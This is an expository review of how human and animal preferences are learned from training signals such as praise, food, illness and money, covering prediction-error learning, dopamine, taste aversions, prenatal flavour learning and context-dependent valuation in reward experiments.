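# How human preferences form through learning, and how they diverge from the signals that trained them

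## What a learned preference is, and how it can diverge from its training signal

A preference is a lasting disposition to choose, seek or avoid something. People are born with some preferences, such as a taste for sweet things, and acquire many others through experience, such as preferences for particular foods, honesty or safe investments. Psychologists, neuroscientists and economists infer preferences mainly from people's choices, because people's accounts of their own motives are often wrong. A training signal is any event that changes a preference during learning. Food, pain, illness, money and praise can all be training signals, and so can an outcome that the learner only watches.

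Suppose a four-year-old's parents praise her whenever she shares her toys, and she begins to share more. A year later, she gives her brother half of her biscuit while both parents are out of the house. She now shares even when they aren't there to praise her, but it isn't obvious what she prefers. She may still want praise and expect her brother to tell their parents. She may share out of habit, with no result in mind. Or she may want her brother to have some biscuit. Each of these would explain why she shared, but they would lead her to act differently in other situations, for instance if her brother were too young to talk or disliked biscuits.

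It also isn't certain that the praise caused the preference. In *On the origin of the reward function*, a review of how people come to value things, Rigoli (2026) notes that very young children help and seek to collaborate in every culture that researchers have examined. Rigoli also distinguishes ends, which a person values in themselves, from means, which a person values only for what they bring. Running can be both for someone who enjoys it and also wants to be healthy. According to Rigoli, no one has yet tested whether reward can turn something as abstract as "being generous" into an end.

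### Selection, reward and preference

What natural selection favoured, what works as a reward within one lifetime, and what a person comes to want are different things, though they are easily confused. Selection favours traits that produce more descendants, but an animal need not want descendants for this to happen, only things that usually lead to them. The standard form of this idea comes from *neuroethology*, the study of the nervous system through natural behaviour. *Neuroethology of reward and decision making* describes rewards as proximate goals that tend to improve survival and mating success.

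*Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* uses the principal–agent problem from economics to explain why selection would not produce a direct desire for reproductive success. In this problem, someone with a goal must work through others whom he controls only indirectly, as when an owner who cannot watch the shop floor sets a bonus scheme and leaves the rest to the manager. Selection has no goals, so this is only an analogy, but the constraints are similar. Selection works over many generations, it cannot specify behaviour for situations that no ancestor met, and gathering and processing information uses some of the organism's resources. Under these constraints, a desire for food or warmth is a workable substitute for a direct desire for reproductive success.

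Reward can fail as a substitute for survival. Rigoli counts addictive drugs among the innate rewards because they produce euphoria in practically everyone, yet nobody thinks they improve survival. Schultz (2024) holds in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* that survival and selection require organisms to maximise reward. That seems true only roughly and on average, across the conditions in which a species evolved.

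Innate incentives are outcomes that people or animals seek or avoid without having learned to. The clearest examples are food, water, sexual partners and pain. Some of them vary in value with bodily state, as food does with hunger. An acquired incentive starts out neutral and, through learning, comes to be sought or avoided for its own sake. In the standard laboratory demonstration, an experimenter repeatedly shows a rat a light and then gives it food. Later the rat will press a lever that produces only the light. The rat may still expect food to follow, so this doesn't prove that it values the light for its own sake. To find out, the experimenter has to make the food unappealing to the rat and then see whether it keeps pressing.

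Praise is hard to classify in this scheme. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that money, school grades and remarks like "This is very good" become rewarding by being paired with many different innate rewards. Rigoli considers the experimental support for this modest at best. Approval may also be innately rewarding, in which case the girl's parents were using an innate reward to teach her a new preference.

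### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Psychologists once assumed that an animal would connect a cue with an outcome so long as the two occurred close together. Leon Kamin's experiments of the late 1960s ruled this out. He trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue alongside it, and the rats learned nothing new about the second cue. The effect has the name blocking, and Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit it with establishing that animals learn when their predictions fail. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into an equation in 1972:

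V(t+1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

V(t) is the value that the learner attaches to a cue on occasion t, R(t) is the reward that arrives, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The part in brackets, reward received minus reward expected, is the prediction error. Suppose that α is 0.2, that a reward counts as 1, and that the cue begins with no value. The reward comes three times and then stops:

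| Occasion | Expected, V(t) | Received, R(t) | Prediction error | New value, V(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0 | −0.488 | 0.390 |
| 5 | 0.390 | 0 | −0.390 | 0.312 |
| 6 | 0.312 | 0 | −0.312 | 0.250 |

Each reward closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so early rewards raise the value most. After n rewards the value is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 0.89 after ten. Once the reward stops, the value falls by a fifth each time and halves in about three occasions, a decline psychologists call extinction. The same rule explains blocking, in which a new cue gains no value when it appears with an old cue that already predicts the whole reward. The learner's expectation is the sum of the values of all the cues present, so the old cue alone brings the error to zero and leaves nothing for the new cue to gain.

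Under this rule, if praise is the girl's only reward for sharing her biscuit, the value of sharing should disappear within a few occasions once the praise stops. If she still shares after fifty unpraised occasions, either another reward has taken over, perhaps her brother's pleasure, or the rule is incomplete.

The rule doesn't explain why an animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one chamber will often respond again in another, or in the same one after enough time has passed. This recovery means that extinction cannot simply erase what the animal learned. The rule also assumes many repetitions, which are rare in ordinary life. Wise, Emery and Radulescu (2024), in *Naturalistic reinforcement learning*, point out that people don't find out whether they like a restaurant by visiting it hundreds of times in quick succession; they draw on memories of particular visits and on what they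 know of similar places.

People may not update values by prediction error even when they get enough repetitions to do so. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven data sets, with 594 participants, from tasks in which people learned by trial and error which action went with which picture. Someone who learns this way should become less likely to repeat a mistake each time it goes unrewarded. Participants avoided their earlier mistakes when they had two or three pictures to remember, but not when they had six, in four of the five data sets that included that many. The best-fitting model combined a quick, forgetful working memory with a slow process that strengthened whatever response the person had made, right or wrong.

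*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* supports a similar view. When people chose repeatedly among four keys for points, the latest reward seemed to replace the chosen key's old value, as if α were 1. These tasks are short and use arbitrary keys, so they may not reveal much about learning over years. But Collins's result suggests that the girl could keep sharing partly because she has shared so often, regardless of what followed.

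### Dopamine and prediction error

The prediction error became well known outside psychology because of recordings from single brain cells. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the Rescorla–Wagner rule to update predictions from moment to moment. In their version, the learner compares its previous forecast with the sum of any reward that has just arrived and its new forecast of future reward. A cue that signals a reward therefore produces a positive error itself, because it raises the learner's forecast.

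In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that midbrain neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine behave very much like this in macaques. As Dudhabhate and Costa recount, between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded cells fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one. They did not respond to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Later experiments tested whether this activity causes learning. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a version of Kamin's procedure, and the rats then learned about the added cue, which blocking should have prevented.

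Researchers now dispute whether dopamine is a pure reward signal. Dopamine release can climb steadily as an animal nears a reward that it fully expects, and dopamine neurons can respond when one reward replaces another of equal size. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* presents evidence that dopamine is also critical to learning about events that carry no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the standard theory significantly or to abandon it. The case for learning from prediction errors doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, since blocking experiments established it from behaviour alone.

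### Stored value and goal-directed choice

A learner can use past rewards in two different ways. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call behaviour goal-directed when it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the person desires that outcome at the moment of choosing. The corresponding computation is called model-based because the chooser consults a mental model of the world. Alternatively, the learner can keep a running estimate of how well an action has turned out and consult only that. This estimate is called a stored value (also "cached" or "model-free" value), and the V in the Rescorla–Wagner rule is the simplest example.

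Planning takes new information into account immediately, but it requires attention and memory, and the amount required grows quickly with each further step considered. A stored value takes almost no effort to use, but it contains no record of which outcome produced it, so it changes only when the person acts again and the result is disappointing.

Suppose the girl moves to a new school, and a cousin warns her that the children there see sharing as showing off. If she shares to win approval and decides by planning, she stops on the first day. If she acts on stored value, she keeps sharing until several cold receptions have lowered her estimate of sharing's value. If she wants other children to have things, she may plan carefully and still share, because the warning is irrelevant to that aim. The distinction between stored value and planning concerns how a person makes a choice, not what the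 person wants. Rigoli proposes that stored value and planning work together, with values stored during learning later serving as the goals of planning.

Habit is closely related to stored value, and many researchers use the terms interchangeably. In the older, stricter sense, a habit is a response that a situation triggers without any estimate of value, whether or not the person still wants the result. Collins's slow process is closer to this kind of habit than to stored value.

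### Wanting and liking

Wanting something can separate from enjoying it, though everyday speech treats the two as nearly the same. The evidence for this began with an experiment by Kent Berridge, who in the 1980s believed, like most of his colleagues, that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how he and his collaborators used a toxin to remove 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine from the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord. To the researchers' surprise, the rats still licked their lips just as healthy rats do when a sweet solution was put into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, but they showed no more enjoyment of it.

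Studies of people support the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, give normal ratings of how much they like milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They reported that both were worthless and that they had been trying the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

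Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts 'wanting' in quotation marks to distinguish this cue-driven pull from conscious desire, which involves thinking about a goal. A person can sincerely desire to give up a drug and still 'want' it. Edmund Rolls takes a more unified view in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*. He argues that a single specification of something as a reward both makes an animal work for it and produces the emotion when it arrives, which is an efficient arrangement for genes to build. The two views may conflict less than they seem to, because wanting and liking could share an origin and still depend on different machinery, one part of which a toxin can destroy.

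A preference, in the sense of something shown in choice, is a form of wanting. What a person enjoys, or says she enjoys, is evidence of what she prefers but not proof of it.

### What counts as divergence

A preference diverges from its training signal when it aims at something other than what the signal rewarded or was meant to teach. Those two can differ, so a preference can match one and diverge from the other. The girl's parents meant to teach her to care about other people, but they rewarded sharing that they could see. If she learns to share only in front of adults, her preference matches what they rewarded but not what they meant to teach. If she shares because her brother is hungry, she has learned to care as her parents hoped, even though her preference aims at something other than what they rewarded.

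Divergence is not always a failure. A child whose parents praised her for owning up may, as an adult, return excess change to a cashier who would never have noticed. Nothing in her training rewarded that, and keeping the money would have left her richer, but few people would call her honesty a defect of learning. A drug user who keeps seeking a drug he no longer enjoys and wants to give up has also diverged from what first rewarded him, and his divergence can fairly be called a failure. Judging whether a divergence is good or bad requires a standard beyond the training signal, such as the teacher's intention, the person's considered wishes or the interests of other people.

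A preference that is slow to change can look like one that has diverged from its training signal. In the worked example, the cue still had a quarter of its maximum value three occasions after the reward stopped, only because the learner was still adjusting. A single unseen act of sharing could also be due to this delay.

An observer also cannot detect the divergence from behaviour during training. A child who wants praise and a child who wants her brother to be fed do the same thing while their parents are in the room. Observers may also misidentify the signal itself. Wise and colleagues warn that what a participant finds rewarding may not match the reward the task implies, though researchers tend to assume that it does. Similarly, the parents may believe that their praise taught the child to share when she actually learned it from her brother's smile.

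Three questions apply to any learned preference. The first is what the signal was, meaning the event that changed the learner, which may differ from the one somebody intended. The second is whether the person or animal learned an end, a means, a stored value or a habit from it. The third is what happened in new conditions, such as when the reward stopped, the onlookers left or familiar options appeared alongside new ones.

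## Food: likes and aversions learned from flavour and illness

### An ice cream before chemotherapy

In 1978 the psychologist Ilene Bernstein published an experiment with 41 children who were receiving treatment for cancer. One group ate an unusual ice cream called Mapletoff, which tasted of maple and black walnut, between 15 minutes and an hour before a kind of chemotherapy that causes nausea and vomiting. A second group had the same kind of chemotherapy but played with a toy beforehand. A third group ate Mapletoff and then had either a drug that doesn't upset the stomach or no drug at all. Two to four weeks later Bernstein offered the children Mapletoff, and Curtis, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics*, report how many took it:

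| Before treatment | Treatment | Chose Mapletoff later |
|---|---|---|
| Mapletoff | Chemotherapy that causes nausea | 21% |
| Toy | Chemotherapy that causes nausea | 67% |
| Mapletoff | Milder drug, or none | 73% |

Sickness alone did not put the children off ice cream, since two thirds of the second group accepted it, and neither did Mapletoff alone. The three groups had only 41 children in total, so one child's choice moves a group's percentage by about seven points. Curtis and colleagues rate the study as low quality, partly because of how it selected the children and its lack of blinding. But the gap between the first group and the other two is wide, and Bernstein later obtained similar results with adult patients.

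Bernstein ran a second test months later, which her former student Roitman (2022) describes in *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans*. This time the children could choose between Mapletoff and another unusual ice cream, Hawaiian Delight. Those who had eaten Mapletoff before getting sick ate as much ice cream in total as the others, but they avoided Mapletoff. Their aversion was specific to that flavour, even though the drug had caused their sickness.

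Adults in this position usually know what made them sick, but this knowledge makes little difference. *Development of food aversions during illness* (Bernstein, 1994) reports that people form strong aversions even when they are fully aware that the food was not to blame. *Classical Conditioning* retells a story about the psychologist Martin Seligman, who fell ill the night after eating filet mignon with béarnaise sauce and still detested the sauce after it became clear that he had caught flu. Stronger evidence than this anecdote comes from rats, which can acquire taste aversions even if they are under full anaesthetic while the drug that sickens them takes effect.

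People who feel nauseated after eating a food seem to find that it tastes bad. If they avoided it only to prevent nausea, they would eat it again once they knew that something else had caused the nausea. In a survey by Pelchat and Rozin, cited by Bernstein, people whose food allergy caused nausea said they disliked the taste of the food. Those who got hives or mouth sores also avoided the food, but they still liked it and wished they could eat it. These are self-reports, which are weaker evidence than choices, but they suggest that nausea can make avoiding a food an end in itself, while people who get hives avoid it only as a means of preventing the reaction.

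### Taste with illness, light and noise with shock

Before the children became sick, they had also seen a clinic, its staff and its equipment. Animals readily connect sickness with a taste and much less readily with a sight or sound, as Garcia and Koelling (1966) showed in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*. They let rats drink saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick, so the rats experienced all three together. They then made some of the rats sick with lithium or radiation and gave others an electric shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been sick avoided mainly the taste, and the rats that had been shocked avoided mainly the light and noise.

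This reversal rules out some simple explanations. If rats just noticed tastes more than lights, both groups should have learned more about the taste. If illness were just a worse punishment than shock, it should have produced the stronger aversion to both cues. The Rescorla–Wagner rule also cannot produce the reversal by giving each cue its own learning rate and each punishment its own strength. The taste's rate would have to be higher than the light's to explain the result with illness, but lower to explain the result with shock. The rate must depend on the combination of cue and outcome.

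Garcia (1981), in *Tilting at the paper mills of academe*, recalled that several journals rejected the paper. Some reviewers complained that it used too many treatments and others that it used too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that varied in size or taste, and again shock made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size, while illness made them avoid a particular taste.

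Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out a more serious problem, which is that neither experiment had any control groups. Shock might simply make rats wary of lights and noises for a while, and illness might make them wary of unfamiliar tastes, without the rats connecting any cue with any outcome. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both kinds of wariness exist, but that the wariness after shock was gone within five minutes and the wariness after illness within six hours.

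They then designed an experiment to exclude the effect of brief wariness. Each rat had one exposure to a spout that gave either a flash of light or a taste of saccharin when licked. Some rats became ill straight afterwards and received a shock the next day, while others received the shock first and became ill the next day. All had therefore experienced both before the test on the sixth day. Rats that had tasted saccharin just before the illness, or seen the light just before the shock, almost completely stopped drinking from the spout that produced that cue. Rats given the other two combinations showed no sign of learning.

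This bias is probably partly innate. Domjan and a colleague found it in day-old rat pups, which have had little time to learn that stomach upsets tend to follow meals. The experiment used the feel of cardboard in place of the light because newborn rats cannot see. The bias isn't absolute, since rats can learn to avoid a taste through shock under other conditions. Although the finding is famous, fewer than a dozen papers have used the full design with two cues and two punishments, by Domjan's count.

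A training signal doesn't teach a learner about everything that came before it. If people share the rats' bias, nausea would be a poor way to teach a child to avoid a hot stove, and a burnt finger a poor way to teach a distaste for a poisonous berry. The bias can also depend on what the animal is doing. *Evolution and Development of Dual Ingestion Systems in Mammals* describes experiments in which rat pups received flavoured milk through a tube in the mouth and then became ill. The pups learned an aversion from one pairing, but learned none if they were attached to their mother's nipple at the time. This exception makes sense because a pup that came to hate its mother's milk would starve. Evolution may have built other learning rules for other problems, such as one that makes siblings who grow up together sexually averse to each other.

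### How a food gets the blame for an illness

In most laboratory experiments, animals learn much more slowly when the outcome follows the cue by more than a few seconds. But taste aversions can form even when illness comes hours after the meal. An animal may eat several foods in that time, and novelty matters most in determining which one it learns to avoid. Animals learn aversions to new foods quickly and to familiar foods only with difficulty.

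*A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how the brain links a flavour to sickness that comes later. The researchers gave mice a sweet grape drink and, half an hour later, an injection that made them sick. Mice that had never tasted the drink developed a strong aversion to it, while mice that had drunk it on four earlier days still preferred it to water. Recordings from single cells in the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain, showed that 34 per cent responded to the drink when it was new and 17 per cent when it was familiar. Almost all of the cells became less active once the mice stopped drinking, so the brain was not simply keeping the flavour in mind. The sickness then reactivated the cells that had responded to the new drink. *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour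 avoidance learning* (Fleming, Pauli and colleagues, 2026) reports that acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, is released in this region both while animals drink something new and while they are ill, and that it helps the aversion to form.

When sudden nausea usually comes from something an animal has just eaten for the first time, it makes sense for the animal to blame the newest food. Even then, it learns to avoid the food, not the poison in it. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* describes early work by Rzóska, who fed rats poisoned bait. The survivors later refused that bait but readily ate a different food containing the same poison.

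Learning to avoid foods eaten before an illness does harm when the illness comes from inside the body. Bernstein gave rats with growing tumours a new diet for ten days. By the end they were eating much less than healthy rats and strongly disliked the diet, although it had done them no harm. When she offered them a different food, their intake nearly doubled. It is less clear whether learned aversions cause much of the appetite loss in human patients, because people eat more varied diets and can usually choose something else. In a study of 84 young cancer patients that Curtis and colleagues review, 62.5 per cent of those on nausea-inducing drugs came to dislike some familiar food within about a week, but so did 35.4 per cent of the comparison group. Such questionnaires evidently also pick up changes in taste unrelated to nausea.

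Doctors can use people's tendency to blame illness on new foods to help patients. Mattes (1994), in *Prevention of food aversions in cancer patients during treatment*, studied 209 patients, some of whom had a distinctive drink, sweet or smell as a "scapegoat" before their first treatments. Patients who developed an aversion to the scapegoat formed 30 per cent fewer aversions to their ordinary foods than the other patients. This comparison groups patients partly by how they reacted, not only by what Mattes gave them, so it may overstate or understate the benefit.

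### Flavours met before birth and in milk

Infants innately like sweet, salty and savoury tastes and reject sour and bitter ones. *The Development and Public Health Implications of Food Preferences in Children* suggests that these preferences may steer them towards energy and protein and away from poisons. Infants also begin to learn about particular flavours before birth, because flavours from the mother's food pass into the amniotic fluid that the fetus swallows.

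The best-known evidence is a randomised trial by Mennella, Jagnow and Beauchamp, *Prenatal and Postnatal Flavor Learning by Human Infants* (2001). One group of women drank carrot juice during the last three months of pregnancy and water while breastfeeding. A second group did the reverse, and a third drank water during both periods. Down To Earth's *A matter of taste* (2000) gives a total of 46 women, about 15 in each group. When the babies were around six months old, the researchers offered them plain cereal and cereal made with carrot juice. Babies exposed to carrot flavour in the womb or through breast milk made fewer negative faces at the carrot cereal than at the plain cereal. Babies whose mothers drank only water did not show this difference.

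Random allocation and the separate pregnancy and breastfeeding groups make it unlikely that the result arose because mothers who drank carrot juice in pregnancy later fed their babies differently. Experiments on rats can separate the effects of pregnancy from those of later feeding more strictly. *Implementing a ‘Vegetables First’ Approach to Complementary Feeding* describes a study in which pups whose mothers had eaten garlic during pregnancy preferred the smell of garlic to that of onion at 12 days old, even when other females had raised them.

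The human evidence is more consistent for some measures than for others. Ustun, Covey and Reissland (2023), in *Chemosensory continuity from prenatal to postnatal life in humans*, pooled studies of infants in their first year and found that exposure to flavours before birth affected some kinds of later response but not others. They also warn against generalising to untested flavours, since the body breaks down different flavour molecules differently.

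Children may remember flavours from the womb for years. Reissland, Einbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Do Human Fetuses Form Long‐Lasting Chemosensory Memories?*, cite a study in which eight- and nine-year-olds whose mothers had eaten garlic during pregnancy liked garlic-flavoured potato more than other children did. Their own study began with 34 fetuses whose mothers took capsules of either carrot or kale powder, and it followed some of them to the age of three. Ultrasound scans at 32 and 36 weeks recorded how the fetuses' faces moved after a single dose. The mothers then took the capsules at least four days a week until the birth. When the children were about three weeks old, and again at about three years, the researchers held both smells under each child's nose and counted the facial expressions that resembled crying. Kale produced about three times as many of these as carrot, but the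 smell of the powder a child's mother had taken produced only about a third as many as the other smell. Children did not reliably smile more at the familiar smell.

Only 12 of the children, six from each group, took part at age three. The statistical model estimated a single effect of familiarity for both ages, using 61 observations from newborns and 24 from three-year-olds. The result is therefore stronger evidence that newborns remember a flavour than that three-year-olds do. Reissland and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the older children remembered the smell from the womb or had accepted the vegetable more readily since birth and so eaten more of it. They did not measure how much carrot or kale the children ate.

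Breast milk also carries flavours, and babies notice them. *Considering Nature and Nurture in the Etiology and Prevention of Picky Eating* reports that babies fed for 25 per cent longer and took 20 per cent more milk when it tasted of vanilla. But that is an immediate response to an interesting flavour, and doesn't show that the babies had learned to like vanilla.

### Repeated exposure and calories

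After weaning, eating a food several times can make a child more willing to eat it. In one trial, parents fed one group of infants carrots as their only vegetable at home, a second group only potatoes, and a third several vegetables but no carrots. Afterwards, the carrot and variety groups ate significantly more carrots than before, but the potato group did not. Familiarity with carrots can't explain the increase in the variety group, so those infants may have learned something more general, for instance that unfamiliar vegetables are usually all right.

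The age at which babies first taste a flavour can also affect whether they accept it. *You Are What You (First) Eat* describes a trial in which babies received either ordinary formula or an unpleasant-tasting formula made from broken-down milk protein, at different ages and for different lengths of time. Babies who first had the unpleasant formula before four months of age came to accept it, which suggests that these early months are a sensitive period for deciding whether a flavour is pleasant.

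The training signal is harder to identify in these cases. A food that an infant has eaten many times without becoming ill is probably safe, and the infant may be learning that it is safe. The mice that had drunk the grape drink on four earlier days behaved as if they had learned that it was safe, since one bout of sickness did not turn them against it. But carrots and formula also contain calories. Because the infant gets the flavour and the energy together, feeding trials like these cannot show which one increased the liking.

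Experiments on mice can separate the effects of taste from those of calories. If researchers deliver sugar directly into a mouse's stomach while it drinks a flavoured liquid that contains no energy, the mouse soon drinks more of the liquid and comes to prefer it, even though it tastes no sugar. Mice with a genetic change that stops them from tasting sweetness can also learn to prefer sugar water, apparently for its calories alone, and this learning depends on dopamine. So mice can learn to prefer a flavour because of what happens in the gut, whether or not it tasted good at first. The studies of infants don't isolate this process in people, though it could well contribute to human preferences for rich foods. Calories can't be the only reason people come to like flavours, because carrots and kale in small quantities deliver little energy, and a fetus gets no extra calories from tasting its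 mother's garlic.

### Sweetness without calories

In fruit, honey and milk, sweetness comes with energy. Artificial sweeteners separate the two. Saccharin, which Garcia and Koelling put in their rats' water, tastes sweet but supplies no calories. Someone who switches from ordinary cola to diet cola still gets the sweet taste without the energy.

Regular diet drinkers seem unlikely to lose their liking for sweetness, because it exists before they could have learned to associate sweetness with calories. *You Are What You (First) Eat* notes that even fetal lambs swallow faster when they receive a sweet solution. If the liking came only from that learning, it should gradually fade in diet drinkers, as an animal stops responding to a cue once the food stops coming. The mouse experiments suggest that the particular flavour of diet cola should not gain the extra liking that calories can add, while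 sweetness itself stays attractive. They don't establish that this happens in people, who drink sweetened drinks for years, often with meals that supply plenty of energy. A person who has diet cola with a pizza may still connect its flavour with calories.

A sweet diet in childhood might also produce a stronger liking for sweetness in adulthood, since early exposure to the flavours in the carrot and formula trials increased acceptance of them. But six-month-olds find carrot mildly pleasant at best, and the formula tastes worse, so liking for both had plenty of room to increase. Liking for sweetness has less room because it is already among the tastes infants like most. The kale and carrot study also found fewer grimaces at a familiar smell but no clear increase in smiles, which suggests that early exposure may do more to remove a dislike than to strengthen an existing liking.

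Eating more sugar later in life would not by itself prove that early sweetness had changed what someone likes. A child who grows up with sweet drinks in the fridge may buy them as an adult out of habit, or because they are cheap, without liking sweetness more than other people do. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how much sweetness children get and, years later, measure how sweet they like an unfamiliar food to be.

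## Points and money: options valued by comparison with their alternatives

A spoonful of carrot gives an infant taste, energy and evidence that carrots are safe, so it is hard to say which of these the infant learned from. Experiments with money or points largely avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the size and probability of every payment. The experimenter can then calculate each option's value and compare it with what people learn to prefer. These preferences depend heavily on which options people saw side by side.

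### Learning in fixed pairs

Most of these experiments follow a plan like that of Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*. Sixty volunteers, mostly in their early twenties, saw two unfamiliar symbols on a screen and chose one by pressing a button. The screen then showed how much money they had won or lost, which was often nothing. Nobody told them what the symbols were worth, so they had to learn by trial and error. Each session used eight symbols in four fixed pairs, and each pair appeared 20 times, mixed in with the others:

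| Pair | Better symbol | Average | Worse symbol | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains | wins €1, 75% of the time | +75 cents | wins €1, 25% of the time | +25 cents |
| Small gains | wins 10 cents, 75% | +7.5 cents | wins 10 cents, 25% | +2.5 cents |
| Small losses | loses 10 cents, 25% | −2.5 cents | loses 10 cents, 75% | −7.5 cents |
| Large losses | loses €1, 25% | −25 cents | loses €1, 75% | −75 cents |

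After two sessions, each with its own symbols, participants took an unexpected transfer test. They saw all 28 possible pairs of the eight symbols from the last session, four times each, and judged which symbol in each pair had the higher value. They saw no outcomes during the test, so they could rely only on what they had already learned.

In training, participants chose the better symbol more often than chance in all four kinds of pair. They did as well with losses as with gains, and slightly worse with 10 cents than with €1. In the transfer test, they chose the better small-gain symbol, worth 7.5 cents on average, in 71 per cent of its comparisons with all the other symbols, but chose the worse large-gain symbol, worth 25 cents on average, in only 41 per cent. They also preferred the better small-gain symbol when the two were compared directly. Participants chose the better small-loss symbol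 more often than the worse small-gain symbol, even though the small-loss symbol could never win them money and the small-gain symbol could never lose them any.

No money depended on the transfer test, so some participants may not have tried very hard, but lack of effort would make their choices more random rather than make them favour the poorer option. Participants also hadn't entirely forgotten the amounts, since on the whole they still preferred symbols that won money to symbols that lost it.

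### Range normalisation

One explanation is that people rescale each reward before they learn from it. Under range normalisation, they measure a reward by its position between the worst and the best rewards in its context:

normalised reward = (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin)

R is the reward, and Rmin and Rmax are the smallest and largest rewards that the options in that context give. The best reward in any context therefore counts as 1 and the worst as 0, whatever the amounts. The learner uses this rescaled reward in place of the actual reward in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

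Suppose the options in one pair pay either 10 points or nothing. Option A pays 10 points a quarter of the time, and its partner does so three quarters of the time. The options in a second pair pay either 1 point or nothing. Option B pays 1 point three quarters of the time, and its partner does so a quarter of the time. A win counts as 1 in both pairs, because (10 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 1 and (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1. The learned value of A therefore settles around 0.25, and the value of B around 0.75.

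| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | 10 points, 25% of the time | 1 point, 75% of the time |
| Average payment | 2.5 points | 0.75 points |
| Alternative during training | better | worse |
| Value under range normalisation | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Someone who learned this way would choose B over A and earn less than a third as much on average. They would make no mistakes within the original pairs, because rescaling never changes which option in a pair is better.

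Most people don't rescale completely. Bavard and colleagues found that their participants' choices fitted best with a weighted mixture of the rescaled reward and the actual one:

learned reward = ω × normalised reward + (1 − ω) × actual reward

The weight ω runs from 0, for someone who learns only the actual amounts, to 1, for someone who learns only the rescaled ones. It averaged about 0.5 in the transfer test, which is more than enough to reverse the preference in the example. If 10 points count as 1 on the scale of actual rewards, A is worth 0.25 on both scales, while B is worth 0.075 on the actual scale and 0.75 on the rescaled one. B's weighted average is therefore higher than A's when ω exceeds about 0.26.

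The rescaling developed during training. A model that used actual amounts predicted choices better than a fully rescaled model in the first half of a session, but worse in the second half. Rescaling was also stronger in a second version of the experiment, where half of the trials showed people what the rejected symbol would have paid. People who realised that the symbols came in fixed pairs tended to rescale more, which suggests that rescaling isn't simply a failure to notice how the task is structured.

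Rescaling also has advantages. Participants with a higher ω chose better in the 10-cent pairs during training, though they did worse in the transfer test. A difference of a few cents is easy to miss on a scale that runs up to a euro, and rescaling makes it as noticeable as a difference of tens of cents. Rescaling also helps solve an old puzzle, raised by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, about how avoiding a shock can be rewarding when the result is that nothing happens. When the alternative is a loss, zero is the best available result, so it counts as 1.

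### Described odds and eleven countries

People might prefer B to A for a simpler reason, which is that B pays out most of the time and many people dislike risk even when they understand the odds. *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (Anllo, Bavard and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the payments from the worked example. The 561 participants learned about the options by trial and error, took a transfer test, and then made some of the same choices again with the amounts and probabilities written on the screen.

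Participants chose A over B only 33 per cent of the time after learning by trial and error, but 60 per cent of the time when they read the odds. A dislike of risk can explain why the second figure is well below 100 per cent. But it should have affected both kinds of choice, so it cannot explain why people favoured A only when they read the odds.

The learned preference for B appeared in all 11 countries: Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. Anllo and colleagues found that its strength did not differ reliably between countries, whereas choices with written odds did. The bias is therefore unlikely to come from one culture's way of thinking about money. However, the participants were less varied than the list of countries implies, because almost all had been to university, their average age was 24, and those in each country came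 from around a single large city.

Other researchers have found context-dependent valuation in mammals, birds and insects. William Hayes, Nicolas Yax and Stefano Palminteri have reported that large language models also show relative encoding when they choose between options based on past outcomes.

### Does the number of alternatives matter?

Divisive normalisation, a well-known alternative to range normalisation, was borrowed from the study of vision. The learner divides each reward by the sum of the rewards in its context, R / ΣR. With two options, the two rules often predict the same choices. In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, Bavard and Palminteri (2023) distinguished between them by adding a third option to some contexts.

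Suppose an option gives about 50 points, and its only alternative gives 14 in one context, while its alternatives give 32 and 14 in another. Divisive normalisation divides each reward by the sum of the rewards in its context, so the option is worth 50/64, or 0.78, in the pair but only 50/96, or 0.52, in the trio. Under range normalisation it is worth 1 in both, because the best and worst rewards are the same. If people used divisive normalisation, they should have come to prefer the best options from pairs to equally good options from trios. They did not, and if anything they preferred the options from trios, which neither rule predicts.

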